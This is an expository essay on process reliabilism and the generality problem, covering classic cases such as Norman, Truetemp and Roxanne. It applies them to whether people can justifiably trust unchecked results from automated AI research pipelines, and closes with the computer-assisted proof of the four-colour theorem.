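# Process reliabilism and trust in the unchecked results of automated researchers

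## What process reliabilism says and what the generality problem is

Process reliabilism is a theory in epistemology, the study of knowledge and the grounds of belief. According to the theory, a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to yield true beliefs and nothing defeats it. Alvin Goldman gave the theory its standard form in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), with eyesight, memory and reasoning as his main examples. The theory now also bears on beliefs produced by automated research pipelines, which combine AI models with prompts, tools, data and selection steps to turn a question into a research result.

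A pipeline can produce more results than its owners have time to read. Many of these will be unchecked results, meaning that no human has examined the data, code or derivation behind them, though a machine may have. Someone may still have read the conclusion. If process reliabilism is correct, a person may believe such a conclusion, provided that the pipeline is reliable enough and the person has no reason to distrust it. Much then depends on how reliable is enough, and on which process has to be reliable.

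### Justification, truth and knowledge

A belief can be true without being justified. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, gives the example of someone who believes, for no good reason, that the number of stars in the universe is even. That belief is unjustified even if it happens to be true. Goldman gives a mathematical example, in which a man called Nelson comes to believe a very complex mathematical truth through utterly confused reasoning. Nelson's belief is also unjustified, although a mathematical truth could not have been false.

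Justified beliefs can be false, because Goldman does not require the processes that produce them to be perfectly reliable. A careful observer in good light sometimes misjudges what she sees.

Edmund Gettier showed in 1963, with short counterexamples, that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* recounts one of them. A man has very good evidence that his friend Jones owns a Ford, and no idea where his friend Brown is. He deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones does not own a Ford, but by coincidence Brown is in Barcelona. The man's belief is true and justified, yet hardly anyone would say that he knows it.

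A reader who asks whether she may believe an unchecked result is asking for something weaker than knowledge. She does not need a guarantee that the result is true, and she may have been justified in believing it even if it later proves false.

### Goldman's definition

Goldman wanted to state the conditions for justified belief without using words such as "evidence" or "good reasons", because a definition in those terms would still have to explain what makes a reason good. He allowed himself "believes", "true", "causes" and probability in the sense of frequency. He argued that some older proposals all fail because they ignore what causes a belief. One of them holds that a belief is justified if the believer cannot doubt it. But during the Watergate affair, Goldman remarks, someone might have been so dazzled by the presidency that they could not doubt Nixon's word, whatever the evidence. That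 person's trust in Nixon would not have been justified, because it was caused by their awe of the presidency.

Goldman concludes that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the processes that cause it. Wishful thinking, guesswork, hasty generalisation and confused reasoning produce unjustified beliefs, and those beliefs are often false. Perception, memory, introspection and good reasoning produce justified beliefs, and most of those are true. Justification also comes in degrees. A hiker who glimpses a mountain goat far off has a less justified belief than one who gets a good look at it from 30 yards, and beliefs formed from distant glimpses are more often wrong.

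Goldman does not say exactly how reliable a process must be, because he thinks the everyday notion of justification is also imprecise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts the threshold somewhere below 1 and presumably well above one half. Goldman also leaves open whether reliability depends on how often a process actually produces true beliefs in the long run or how often it would do so in other realistic circumstances. He thinks people rarely need to choose because they assume that the two rates are roughly the same.

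The next step is to separate processes by what goes into them. A belief-independent process takes no beliefs as input; seeing is the usual example. A belief-dependent process, such as inference or memory, works on beliefs that the person already has. It would be unfair to demand that inference produce mostly true beliefs regardless of what it starts from, since the best reasoning goes wrong when the premises are false. Goldman therefore asks of these processes only conditional reliability, the tendency of a process to give true outputs when its inputs are true. The definition then has a base clause, a clause that can apply again and again, and a clause that shuts the door:

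1. If a belief results immediately from a belief-independent process that is reliable, the belief is justified.
2. If a belief results immediately from a belief-dependent process that is at least conditionally reliable, and the beliefs that the process worked on are themselves justified, the belief is justified.
3. No other belief is justified.

The hiker's case illustrates both clauses. She sees the goat from 30 yards and believes that it is there, which falls under the first clause. The next day she remembers the goat and infers that there was a mammal on the hill. Both the memory and the inference fall under the second clause. If she had believed in the goat only through wishful thinking, her later inference would have been just as sound, but her conclusion would have been unjustified, because every step in a belief's history has to satisfy one of the clauses. Similarly, a pipeline that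 analyses data flawlessly is conditionally reliable, but its analysis cannot make up for a corrupted data set.

Goldman concedes in a note that a series of processes, each reliable but imperfect, may be extremely unreliable as a whole, yet his clauses would still count the final belief as justified. Suppose that each of twenty steps succeeds 95 per cent of the time, that they fail independently, and that any one failure spoils the result. The chain then succeeds about 36 per cent of the time. Goldman answers that he is describing the ordinary notion of justification, which people formed without noticing this problem, and that a stricter theory might be possible. That is an adequate defence of his analysis, but it doesn't help someone relying on a long pipeline, who needs the success rate of the entire chain.

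Goldman also considered how much of a belief's history belongs to the process. With some hesitation, he counted only events inside the believer's nervous system. When a person accepts a pipeline's conclusion, those events are mostly reading and trusting, and nearly everything that makes the conclusion right or wrong happened elsewhere. Trusting the pipeline could itself be treated as a process, with a high success rate if the pipeline is good, but Goldman was wary of processes defined so narrowly that they cover only one source. If the Pope were infallible, believing whatever he asserted would be perfectly reliable, but Goldman still would not call the resulting beliefs justified. He suggested, as one plausible restriction, that only processes open to inputs of any content should count.

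Later reliabilists have relaxed the requirement that the process that justifies a belief take place within one person's head. Sanford Goldberg, in a 2010 argument recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagines an informant whose eyesight on one occasion is not quite reliable enough to justify a belief. The informant passes the belief on to a hearer, who handles the testimony faultlessly. Goldberg holds that the hearer's belief is also unjustified, because the informant's perception was poor. If he is right, the reliability of a process in one person can affect whether another person's belief is justified. Goldberg's informant is human, so applying his conclusion to machines requires further argument.

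### Defeaters

A reliable process is not enough to make a belief justified. Goldman describes a man, Jones, whose parents tell him that he had amnesia at the age of seven and later developed false memories of that time. The story is made up and his memories are genuine, but he has excellent reason to trust his parents. He goes on believing the memories anyway. Most people would say that he is no longer justified. His parents' story, though false, is a defeater, a reason available to the believer that removes the justification a belief would otherwise have.

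Goldman's repair is to count a belief as justified if it results from a reliable process and no other reliable or conditionally reliable process available to the believer would have led her to give the belief up, had she used it as well. Jones could have thought through what his parents told him, and this would have led him to give up his belief. A more obvious repair is to require that the believer also be justified in thinking the process reliable. Goldman rejects this for his basic clause because it puts the word "justified" back into the definition. A weaker version requires only that the believer have a reliably caused belief about where the first belief came from, but this would deny justified beliefs to small children and animals, who have no views on the matter.

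Goldman limits "available" processes to things like recalling evidence that one already has and working out what it implies, and excludes gathering new evidence. On this reading, someone's belief in an unchecked result is not defeated merely because she could have opened the files and found a mistake. But it may well be defeated if she already knows that the same pipeline invented data the week before and ignores this.

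Philosophers have found faults in Goldman's clause. Beddor describes a museum visitor, Dina, who sees a red sculpture. A staff member tells her that it is white and lit by hidden red lights. The curator then explains that the staff member has confused it with another exhibit. Dina should get back at least some of her justification for believing that the sculpture is red. Yet believing the staff member is still a reliable process available to her, and using it would still make her drop the belief, so the clause still counts the belief as defeated. One could require that the other process be one the believer should have used, but that "should" is a judgement about good believing, the kind of term Goldman set out to do without. Philosophers agree that defeaters exist but dispute whether a reliabilist can define them in reliabilist terms.

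### Internalism and externalism

On Goldman's theory, a person can be justified in believing something without knowing that she is justified and without being able to give any justification. Many philosophers found this hard to accept in 1979, and some still reject it. Goldman's example is forgotten evidence. Someone learned a fact long ago on excellent grounds and still believes it, but has forgotten the grounds. She may be unable to defend the belief if asked, but it is still justified.

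Views of this kind are externalist. Internalists hold that justification depends entirely on what is internal to the believer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* distinguishes two accounts of what counts as internal. Accessibilists hold that whatever justifies a belief must be something the believer can reach by reflection or introspection, while mentalists hold that it must be part of the believer's mental life or depend on it. The access requirement matters most for the contrast with Goldman, because whether a process is reliable depends on what the world is like, and believers usually cannot tell whether it is reliable by reflection alone.

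The best-known argument for internalism is the new evil demon problem. In Beddor's version, a woman named Renée seems to be living an ordinary life, but a deceiving demon causes all her experiences. She seems to be drinking coffee, but there is no cup. Her perception is thoroughly unreliable, so on the simple theory none of her perceptual beliefs is justified. But she has the same experiences as someone who really is drinking coffee, and it seems harsh to say that she ought to believe anything else. Some externalists answer that Renée is blameless but not justified, just as a driver with a faulty speedometer can break the speed limit without being at fault. Beddor is not satisfied with this answer, because Renée seems to believe as she should, which is more than having an excuse.

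Other examples count against internalism. Amia Srinivasan describes a young British woman of Arab descent, Nour, who leaves a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist against Arabs, though she cannot point to anything he did. He is in fact racist, and she registered his subtle cues without being aware of them. Srinivasan thinks that Nour knows this about him and that her belief is justified, although she has no access to what justifies it. An internalist must either say that Nour should have given up a correct belief or find some ground for it that she can access.

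The dispute affects what a user of a pipeline needs in order to be justified in believing an unchecked result. On the externalist view, the pipeline must be reliable and she must have no defeater. On an accessibilist view, she must also be able to bring to mind something that supports the result. A record of earlier results that other people confirmed could serve, even without the proof or the data, provided she is aware of it. An internalist can therefore allow belief in a result that nobody has checked, but will not allow it when the user has no idea whether the pipeline is reliable, even if it is.

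### The generality problem

The discussion so far has assumed that a single process produces each belief. Conee and Feldman (1998) argue in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* that this is never the case, and that process reliabilism therefore fails.

In their deliberately ordinary example, Smith, who has good eyesight and knows her trees, looks out of a window one sunny afternoon, sees a maple nearby and believes that there is a maple near the house. Light reaches her eyes, nerves fire, and she forms the belief. This particular sequence of events is a process token. It happens only once, so it has no success rate. Only a process type, a general kind to which the token belongs, can produce true beliefs 80 or 95 per cent of the time.

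The token belongs to many types. It is a case of forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. It is also a case of judging that a maple is near from a typically maple-like visual experience, which is much more reliable. Because Smith is looking through a pane of glass, it is also a case of naming the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which people are generally bad at. All three descriptions are accurate, but whether Smith's belief is justified depends on which one the theorist picks, and the theory so far gives no basis for picking. The generality problem is to say which of a token's many types is the one whose reliability counts.

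Goldman had noticed the difficulty himself. He observed that a process can be described so narrowly that it occurs only once. If reliability is simply the actual frequency of success, that type is perfectly reliable when the belief is true and perfectly unreliable when it is false, so a belief would be justified exactly when it was true. Nelson's confused reasoning would then count as perfectly reliable. Very broad types fail too. Sight in general includes both the close look and the distant glimpse, so it would give both hikers on Goldman's mountain the same degree of justification. Goldman thought that ordinary people classify processes broadly, but he admitted that he could not say what rule they follow.

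Conee and Feldman set three requirements for a solution. First, it must be principled, so types can't be chosen case by case to get the verdict one already wanted. They compare this to claiming that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, which explains nothing if the only way to find the suitable type is to see which horse won. Second, the solution must give defensible verdicts, so that the reliability of the chosen types plausibly goes along with how justified the beliefs are. Third, it must remain true to the spirit of reliabilism. A rule with only two relevant types, belief based on adequate evidence and belief based on inadequate evidence, might give defensible verdicts, but it would fail this third requirement because the verdicts would depend on evidence rather than reliability.

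Without a solution, they argue, process reliabilism has no implications about any particular belief. They look for a solution in common sense, in science and in the context of conversation, find none, and call the prospects "worse than bleak". Beddor, who writes almost three decades later and considers newer proposals, is cautiously optimistic about reliabilism in general but treats this question as still under debate.

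Even once the type is settled, its reliability depends on which situations are counted. Conee and Feldman borrow William Alston's answer that a process type is reliable if its results would mostly be true across a wide variety of situations that people typically meet. They add in a note that it is unclear who the "people" are and what is typical for them. These difficulties also arise for machines. A single conclusion about a protein can be classed as the output of a certain pipeline, of that pipeline working on biology, or of that pipeline working on biology with little data and a new version of the model. The success rates of these types may differ greatly, and anyone who quotes one of them has already chosen a type.

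### Reliability, evidence of reliability and action

To ask whether one can trust a pipeline's unchecked results is to ask at least three things, and the answers can differ.

Whether a process is reliable depends on how often processes of the relevant type give true results, not on anyone's opinion. Goldman holds that, defeaters aside, a belief is justified if and only if the process that produced it is reliable. But because of the generality problem, whether a process is reliable has no definite answer until someone specifies the process and the range of cases.

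A pipeline could be right 98 per cent of the time before anyone has tested it or has reason to think it reliable. Beddor points out that a reliabilist can apply the theory again to the belief that a process is reliable. The belief that one's eyesight is reliable, for example, also comes from some process, perhaps remembering how seldom one's eyes have misled one, and if that process is reliable, the belief is justified too. This is a fair answer to a sceptic who claims that such beliefs could never be justified, but it gives little guidance to a laboratory director who has to decide whether to accept a batch of results. She wants to know whether she would be justified in believing the results before she believes them, and Goldman treats this use of "justified" separately. On his account, she is justified in advance if some reliable way of forming the belief is open to her from her present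 state of mind, and she needs evidence about the pipeline to tell whether one is.

Whether it is right to act on a result depends on the stakes as well as on how likely the result is to be true. Conee and Feldman note that the standard for calling a thing reliable varies with how important it is to rely on it, and it can vary widely. Suppose that acting on a true result brings a gain of G, acting on a false one brings a loss of L, and doing nothing brings neither. If the result is true with probability p, acting brings a gain on average when p is greater than L/(G + L). This threshold is 0.5 when the gain and loss are equal, and 0.99 when the loss is 99 times the gain. A chemist may therefore run a cheap experiment based on a result she does not believe, and a doctor may be fully justified in believing that a drug is safe and still wait for someone to check before giving it to a patient.

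## Norman, Mr Truetemp and Roxanne, believers who cannot vouch for their source

On Goldman's theory, a person with no defeater can justifiably believe a reliable pipeline's results before anyone has reason to think it reliable. Critics have attacked this consequence with stories about people who have an excellent source of information but cannot say why anyone should trust it. Laurence BonJour uses the case of Norman to argue that the resulting beliefs are not justified, and Keith Lehrer uses Mr Truetemp to argue that they are not knowledge. Jonathan Vogel's Roxanne raises a different problem, because she seems able to use her petrol gauge to establish that the gauge is reliable.

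### Norman

BonJour published the case of Norman in 1980. Norman is clairvoyant, and his clairvoyance is never wrong. He has never tested it, and he has no evidence for or against such powers in himself or anyone else. One morning, his clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York City. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, no image or sensation comes with the belief.

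Beddor quotes the main passages of BonJour's argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A reliable process produced Norman's belief, so simple reliabilism implies that the belief is justified.
2. Suppose Norman thinks that he is clairvoyant and relies on this. He has no reason at all to think so. That makes the thought irrational, and the belief about the President that he builds on it is irrational too.
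3. Suppose instead that he does not think he is clairvoyant. Then, as far as he can tell, he has no way of knowing where the President is, and he ought to treat the belief as a baseless hunch and drop it.
4. Either way his belief is irrational, and therefore unjustified.
5. So a reliable process is not sufficient for justification.

BonJour also described two other clairvoyants, Casper and Maud, who trust their powers despite substantial evidence against them. Goldman's clause about defeaters rules out justification in both cases. Norman's case is harder because BonJour stipulates that he has no contrary evidence.

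The third step assumes that a rational person gives up a belief when she cannot see how she could have acquired it. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, objects that BonJour's case against externalism depends on a highly questionable idea of rationality and responsibility. People do keep believing facts whose source they have forgotten, and Goldman counted such beliefs as justified. But unlike Norman, they can explain how they probably acquired these beliefs, because they know they have learned many other things and forgotten where.

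In a later passage, reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Laurence BonJour*, BonJour grants that externalism may offer conceptions of knowledge or of justification, but insists that "having a reason is an essentially internalist notion". If he is right, Norman's belief might meet a reliabilist's standard even though Norman has no reason to hold it.

### Mr Truetemp

Lehrer was writing about knowledge rather than justification. In *Theory of Knowledge* (1990), he holds that someone who believes a gauge without any idea whether it works may acquire correct information but does not know that it is correct. He mentions a person who looks at a stopped clock at noon, when it happens to show the right time. Most people would agree that this person does not know the time. Lehrer goes further and denies knowledge even to someone whose clock is running properly, if she has no idea that it is.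 One test he proposes is whether she can say how she knows.

Mr Truetemp carries an instrument of this kind in his head. In Beddor's adaptation, he goes to hospital for what he takes to be routine brain surgery. The surgeon secretly implants a "Tempucomp", an extremely accurate thermometer joined to a small computer that turns its readings into thoughts. After he leaves, it strikes Truetemp that the temperature outside is exactly 74.5 degrees, and he believes it. The argument, restated for justification, is this:

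1. The device is extremely accurate, so the process behind Truetemp's belief is reliable.
2. He doesn't know about the device and never checks his thought against anything else.
3. Ordinary people cannot sense the temperature to a fraction of a degree, and he has no reason to think that he is different.
4. A person in this position is not justified in believing that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside.
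5. So a reliable process is not sufficient for justification.

The Truetemp case has the same conclusion as BonJour's, but it rules out some replies that reliabilists could make about Norman. They could say that clairvoyance doesn't work in the actual world, or that it conflicts with what everyone believes about the world, and that a process has to be reliable by one of those standards. Neither reply helps with Truetemp, since nobody has ever had a Tempucomp or formed an opinion about one. Other reliabilists judge a process by how it performs when conditions allow it to fulfil its function. But the Tempucomp's designer intended it to register the temperature accurately, which makes that its function, and it does this very well. Beddor concludes that this approach doesn't explain why Truetemp would lack justification.

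A user of an automated research pipeline might partly resemble Truetemp, because the pipeline is also an artefact that people designed to be accurate. But Truetemp takes the thought for his own, whereas the user knows that her belief comes from a pipeline. She can therefore ask how well the pipeline has performed, and what she has heard about similar systems can count for or against it.

### Goldman's appeal to defeaters

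Goldman answered BonJour in *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986) by denying that Norman could lack evidence about whether he is clairvoyant. Norman ought to reason that if he were clairvoyant, he would have noticed by now. He would have found himself with beliefs he couldn't explain, and when he checked them in other ways, they would usually have turned out true. Since nothing like this has happened, he probably has no such power. On this view, Norman has a defeater he has overlooked. Truetemp has one as well, because he knows how unlikely it is that he can sense temperatures to a fraction of a degree.

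Beddor tests the reply by removing the defeater. Baby Norman believes by sight that his mother is standing over his cot, and by reliable clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen. He has not had time to notice the lack of evidence for clairvoyance. Beddor is inclined to say that the baby's clairvoyant belief is justified, and thinks there is at least an important difference between him and the adult. Some philosophers still feel that the clairvoyant belief is less justified than the visual one. Even so, the comparison suggests that the adult's background knowledge explains much of the original verdict.

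The reply needs a workable account of defeat, and Goldman's had trouble with defeaters that are themselves defeated. Beddor repairs it by explaining defeat in terms of reasons. A state such as a perceptual experience gives someone a reason to believe something if a reliable process available to her would lead from that state to the belief. A reason is undercut when she also has a reason to think that it does not indicate the truth. Beddor borrows John Pollock's procedure for working out which reasons survive. Every reason is "in" at level 0. At each later level, a reason is in unless some reason that was in at the previous level defeats it. A reason is ultimately undefeated if it stays in from some level onwards.

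Suppose a pipeline reports that a compound binds to a certain protein, which gives the user a reason to believe that it does. She also knows that AI systems often state falsehoods with confidence, which undercuts the report. But she has the results of a trial in which outsiders examined a random sample of this pipeline's earlier findings and confirmed nearly all of them, which undercuts the general worry. At level 0 the report, the worry and the trial results are all in. At level 1 the report is out because of the worry, and the worry is out because of the trial results. At level 2 the report comes back in, because nothing that was in at level 1 defeats it, and it stays in after that. Without the trial, it would stay out.

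So under Goldman's reply, a user who can point to a system's good record is justified in trusting its results, but an adult who knows that AI systems go wrong and has no evidence to offset this is not. This result is sensible, and it narrows the practical difference between Goldman and his critics, because almost any adult who relies on an unfamiliar source will have general grounds for suspicion that only evidence about the source can remove.

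### Lyons's restriction to primal systems

Jack Lyons thinks the trouble with Norman and Truetemp is where their powers came from. He suggests that readers imagine Norman's clairvoyance came from something like a recent accident with radioactive waste. On his theory, a belief that does not rest on inference is justified only if it is reliably formed and comes from a "primal system". This is a cognitive system that has developed through a combination of learning and innate constraints, and whose outputs the person cannot trace by introspection to any train of reasoning. Unlike eyesight, an implanted thermometer is not a primal system.

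Lyons supports this with Nyrmoon, a member of an alien species that evolved reliable clairvoyance by picking up faint energy signals from distant events. Nyrmoon is too unreflective to have any view of how reliable his clairvoyance is, yet Lyons judges his beliefs to be justified. Beddor replies with a cousin, Noramoon, who lacks clairvoyance at birth because of a defect. An hour later she is exposed to radioactive waste, which makes her even better at it than the others. Lyons's theory implies that Nyrmoon's beliefs are justified and hers are not. Beddor is inclined to think that they are equally justified, and it is hard to see why an accident in the first hour of life should matter so much to an adult with perfect results. Nyrmoon's beliefs may instead be justified by evidence, since he has presumably used his clairvoyance before without mishap and lives among others who use theirs.

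Lyons's restriction is of little help to someone who relies on a pipeline. A pipeline is not part of anyone's innate endowment, but the restriction applies only to beliefs that do not rest on inference. A user can infer that a result is true from the fact that the pipeline produced it and her belief that the pipeline is usually right. Her conclusion is then justified only if that belief is justified, and she wanted to find out whether it is.

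Goldman later proposed a different explanation of why people reject Norman's belief. According to this "approved-list" theory, people sort processes into reliable and unreliable ones by their track records. When they hear about a new case, they look for the process on their lists or for one that resembles it. Norman's power resembles extra-sensory perception, which many people list as unreliable, so they call his belief unjustified even when someone tells them that his power is reliable. If the theory is right, two people with different experiences of AI may disagree about whether a pipeline's user has a justified belief, even if they agree on the facts of her case. But the theory describes how people attribute justification, so the user can't learn from it whose list to adopt.

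### Adding evidence to reliability

If Norman and Truetemp lack evidence, a theorist could require it, as Juan Comesaña's version of reliabilism does. On his view, a belief is justified only if a reliable process produced it from evidence the believer has. The requirement draws on a distinction that any theory needs, between having good grounds for a belief and basing the belief on them. In Beddor's example, all of Hercule Poirot's clues indicate that the groundskeeper is the murderer, but Poirot believes it only because he consulted a ouija board, so his belief as he holds it is not justified. Comesaña says that Norman's belief just "pops up" and has no evidence behind it.

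But it is easy to give Norman something that looks like evidence. Suppose each clairvoyant belief arrives with a particular ringing in his ears, which occurs only when the belief is true. If evidence supports a belief whenever it makes the belief objectively probable, the ringing supports Norman's belief as strongly as anything could. Comesaña came to think this account of support is too generous. In one of his examples, a trainee doctor sees a pattern of symptoms that only one disease can cause, but hasn't studied the material and doesn't know of the connection. The symptoms make the disease practically certain, yet they don't seem to support a diagnosis by the trainee.

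A pipeline's report resembles those symptoms. It may be an excellent sign that the result is true, but a person with no idea how often the pipeline is right cannot recognize it as one. Comesaña's later theory accommodates this with a notion of evidential probability that he does not define in terms of reliability. Beddor points out that this gives up Goldman's aim of explaining justification without relying on other epistemological notions.

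Goldman later worked on combining reliability with evidence. One way is to require that a reliable process produce the belief and that the believer's total evidence support it. Beddor finds this unsatisfying as a theory, because it leaves "support" unexplained and doesn't say why justification should need both parts. These are fair objections to a definition, but the double requirement works well as a standard for accepting a pipeline's results. It excludes a user who trusts a reliable pipeline without evidence, and one who trusts an unreliable pipeline because of a misleading record. It accepts a user whose pipeline is reliable and who has sound evidence that it is. Such evidence can easily be worthless, as the next case shows.

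### Roxanne

Vogel presented Roxanne in 2000 as a problem for reliabilism about knowledge. Briesen, in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, restates it for justification. Roxanne drives a car with a petrol gauge that works. She has never checked it, and has no reason to think either that it is reliable or that it isn't. The argument is as follows:

1. Roxanne sees that the gauge reads "full". Her eyesight is reliable, so she is justified in believing that it does.
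2. She concludes from the reading that the tank is full. The gauge works, so this is a reliable way of forming beliefs, and her belief about the tank is justified.
3. She deduces that the gauge is right on this occasion. Deduction from justified beliefs gives justified beliefs.
4. She does the same on many other days, with many different readings, and concludes from this unbroken record that the gauge is reliable. Induction from a long record is a reliable way of reasoning, so reliabilism implies that this belief is justified too.
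5. But nobody can become justified in believing that a gauge is reliable just by reading it over and over.
6. So reliabilism is false.

Roxanne is bootstrapping when she concludes that a source is reliable from a track record that only the source itself has confirmed. The objection is that Goldman's clauses together allow her to use the gauge without any view of its reliability and then conclude from its readings that it is reliable. One can make this objection and still accept that she is justified in believing that her tank is full.

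One answer is that bootstrapping is an unreliable process. Suppose 60 of 100 cars have working gauges and all 100 drivers reason as Roxanne does. All will conclude that their gauges are reliable, and 40 will be wrong. Vogel objected that this answer depends on an arbitrary choice of process type, that reliabilists need circular reasoning to answer sceptics, and that it is unclear how reliable steps could add up to an unreliable whole.

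Jonathan Weisberg found a fault in Roxanne's final, inductive step. His "No Feedback" rule, roughly, forbids using conclusions drawn from data to support a further conclusion that the data alone would not support. Roxanne's data are the gauge readings, and without the claims about the tank that she derived from them, they don't support the claim that the gauge is accurate. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, think that Weisberg rejects too much and that more modest restrictions are enough to save reliabilism. Scientists often use part of a theory to interpret the measurements that test it, and such a test has some value if the measurements could have counted against the theory.

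Briesen answers Vogel's other objections. One, that the choice of process type is arbitrary, is the generality problem again, and reliabilists have to solve that anyway. Another concerns sceptics, who may deny that anyone's beliefs about the world are justified, or deny only that anyone is justified in thinking those beliefs justified. A reliabilist can answer the first denial without circular reasoning, by rejecting the assumption that justification always needs evidence. Briesen concedes that answering the second does seem to need circular reasoning, but he thinks reliabilism can do without that answer. His defence succeeds only if the generality problem has a solution on which Roxanne's process counts as unreliable, because the process never fails when it is described as "bootstrapping from a working gauge".

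Robert Nozick proposed that knowledge requires sensitivity, which means that a person who knows something would not believe it on the same basis if it were false. Roxanne's belief in her gauge fails this test, because if the needle were stuck at "full", she would still believe on the same basis that it was always right. Titelbaum calls an inquiry like hers a no-lose investigation, since it could only ever favour the hypothesis.

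### Easy knowledge

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem arises not only for reliabilism but for any theory that allows basic knowledge, which Kallestrup defines as knowledge that someone has because a process is reliable, without first knowing that it is. Cohen called it the problem of easy knowledge. One form of it is bootstrapping, and the other takes only a single deduction. For example, a museum visitor sees that a sculpture is red and deduces that it is not a white sculpture under red lights. She has not looked at the lights, and her only evidence is the sculpture's red colour, which a white sculpture under red lights would also appear to have.

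The obvious remedy is to require that people know a source is reliable before it can give them knowledge, but this leads to scepticism if the rule covers eyesight, memory and reasoning. People learn that a source is reliable by using some source, and the same rule applies to that one, so nobody could gain any knowledge. Cohen's solution distinguishes a simpler kind of knowledge, which animals also have, from the reflective kind. Becker (2013), in *Why reliabilism does not permit easy knowledge*, attributes reliabilism's version of the problem to a crude understanding of "reliable". Titelbaum thinks that avoiding both scepticism and no-lose investigations requires giving up either externalism or the principle that justification carries over to what one's beliefs entail.

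This dilemma is much less serious for instruments than for human faculties. A person cannot test perception, memory and reasoning without using at least one of them, but a driver can test a gauge without relying on it, and a laboratory can do the same with a pipeline. The laboratory can therefore require evidence that the pipeline is reliable before trusting it, while still letting its staff trust their eyes without such evidence.

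### One hundred approved results

Suppose a model writes 100 research results, a copy of the same model reviews and approves them all, and the owner records a success rate of 100 per cent. For each result, she has reasoned that the model asserted it, that it is true because the reviewer approved it, and that the model was therefore right. This is Roxanne's argument, except that the owner consults the same source twice. If the model wrongly treats a statistical test as suitable for a certain kind of data, it will misuse the test as author and approve the misuse as reviewer, so the record would be perfect whether 95 of the results were true or only 60.

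A probability calculation shows how little evidence the record provides. Suppose the owner initially thinks it equally likely that the model is right 95 per cent of the time and that it is right 60 per cent of the time. If the copy approves everything, it will give 100 approvals whichever hypothesis is true, so her confidence in the 95 per cent hypothesis should stay at 50 per cent.

She may hope that the copy does better than that, since a second run can catch chance slips in the first. Suppose it has an independent 50 per cent chance of catching each error and never rejects a true result. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time would then have 100 results out of 100 approved about 8 per cent of the time, and a model that is right 60 per cent of the time would do so about twice in ten billion attempts. If the owner knew the copy to be that good, the perfect record would be very strong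 evidence that the model is the more reliable one. But if she thinks it just as likely that the copy catches nothing, the record should raise her confidence in the model only from 50 to about 52 per cent. It would mainly be evidence that the copy is useless as a reviewer, and her confidence that it catches nothing should rise from 50 to about 96 per cent.

Suppose that, instead of using the copy, she draws 20 of the 100 results at random and has specialists repeat the work using a method that catches every error. They confirm all 20. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time would pass this test about 36 times in 100, and one that is right 60 per cent of the time about 4 times in 100,000. Her confidence that the model is right 95 per cent of the time, rather than 60, should rise from 50 to about 99.99 per cent. The 20 independent checks are much stronger evidence than the 100 approvals,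 because the specialists would probably have found an error if the model were poor.

### How far independence must go

Briesen's example of an independent check on the gauge is a dipstick, which measures Roxanne's petrol without relying on the gauge, so the two can disagree. A check only has to be independent of the fault it is meant to detect. Roxanne reads both the dipstick and the gauge with the same eyes, so comparing them would not reveal that she was misreading every number in the same way, but that doesn't matter when the gauge is what she doubts.

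For a pipeline, this means different checks catch different faults. Running the code again on the same data can expose a random failure, but it will repeat a mistake in the code. A program written by someone else may catch that mistake and still give the wrong answer if the data are corrupt. A new experiment in another laboratory can expose bad data, unless both laboratories use the same faulty reagent. The checker may be a machine, but the owner needs some reason to think its mistakes differ from the author's, and she can't get that reason by asking the author or a copy of it. Choosing a model from a different company is not enough, because both models may have learned the same falsehood from the same texts.

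The result she wants to believe need not be among the 20 that were checked. If those 20 were a random sample, their success is evidence about the 80 that nobody has checked. It would be poor evidence if the pipeline had chosen the 20, or if the 20 were all easy questions and the rest were hard. The sample's size also limits how much she can claim. A pipeline that was right 86 per cent of the time would still pass all 20 checks about one time in twenty. To rule out every success rate below 99 per cent with the same confidence, she would need about 300 checks without a failure.

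## The four-colour theorem and belief on a computer's word

Specialists can repeat a sample of a pipeline's work only if the work is short enough for a person to do. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with the help of a computer calculation far too long for anyone to redo by hand. Most mathematicians came to believe the theorem anyway, and philosophers have argued ever since about what that belief is based on.

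### The theorem and its proof

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a stretch of border have different colours, provided each country is in one piece. Countries that meet only at a point may match. Thomas's *An update on the Four-Color Theorem* traces the question to 1852, when Francis Guthrie noticed that he needed only four colours to colour a map of the counties of England. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 and Peter Guthrie Tait published another in 1880. Both proofs were wrong, and each stood for eleven years before someone pointed out the fault.

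Later proofs build on Kempe's. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take the smallest of them. We need only consider maps in which exactly three borders meet at every corner. If such a map has N corners, E borders and F countries, counting the surrounding sea as a country, then 3N = 2E, and Euler's formula gives N − E + F = 2. The average country therefore has 2E/F = 6 − 12/F borders. This is less than six, so some country has at most five. Kempe planned to remove a border of that country, colour the smaller map with four colours, and then recolour parts of it until a colour was free for the country he had removed. This works for countries with up to four borders. With five, Kempe had to swap colours along two chains of countries in turn, and the first swap can spoil the second.

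Appel and Haken replaced Kempe's five-sided country with a long list of larger arrangements called configurations. They had to show that each configuration is reducible, meaning that it cannot occur in a smallest counterexample because replacing it with something smaller would give a smaller counterexample. They also had to show that the list is unavoidable, meaning that every smallest counterexample contains at least one configuration from it. If both claims are true, there is no smallest counterexample, and so no counterexample at all.

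Appel and Haken used a computer to establish reducibility. A program of this kind lists the ways to colour the ring of countries around a configuration. For colourings that don't extend to the countries inside, it tests whether swaps like Kempe's always lead to one that does, or whether a smaller filling for the ring would exclude the bad colourings. Gonthier, in *Formal Proof* (2008), puts the number of cases at about 20 million for a ring of 14 countries. Appel and Haken's list had well over a thousand configurations, and the calculation took about 1,200 hours of computer time.

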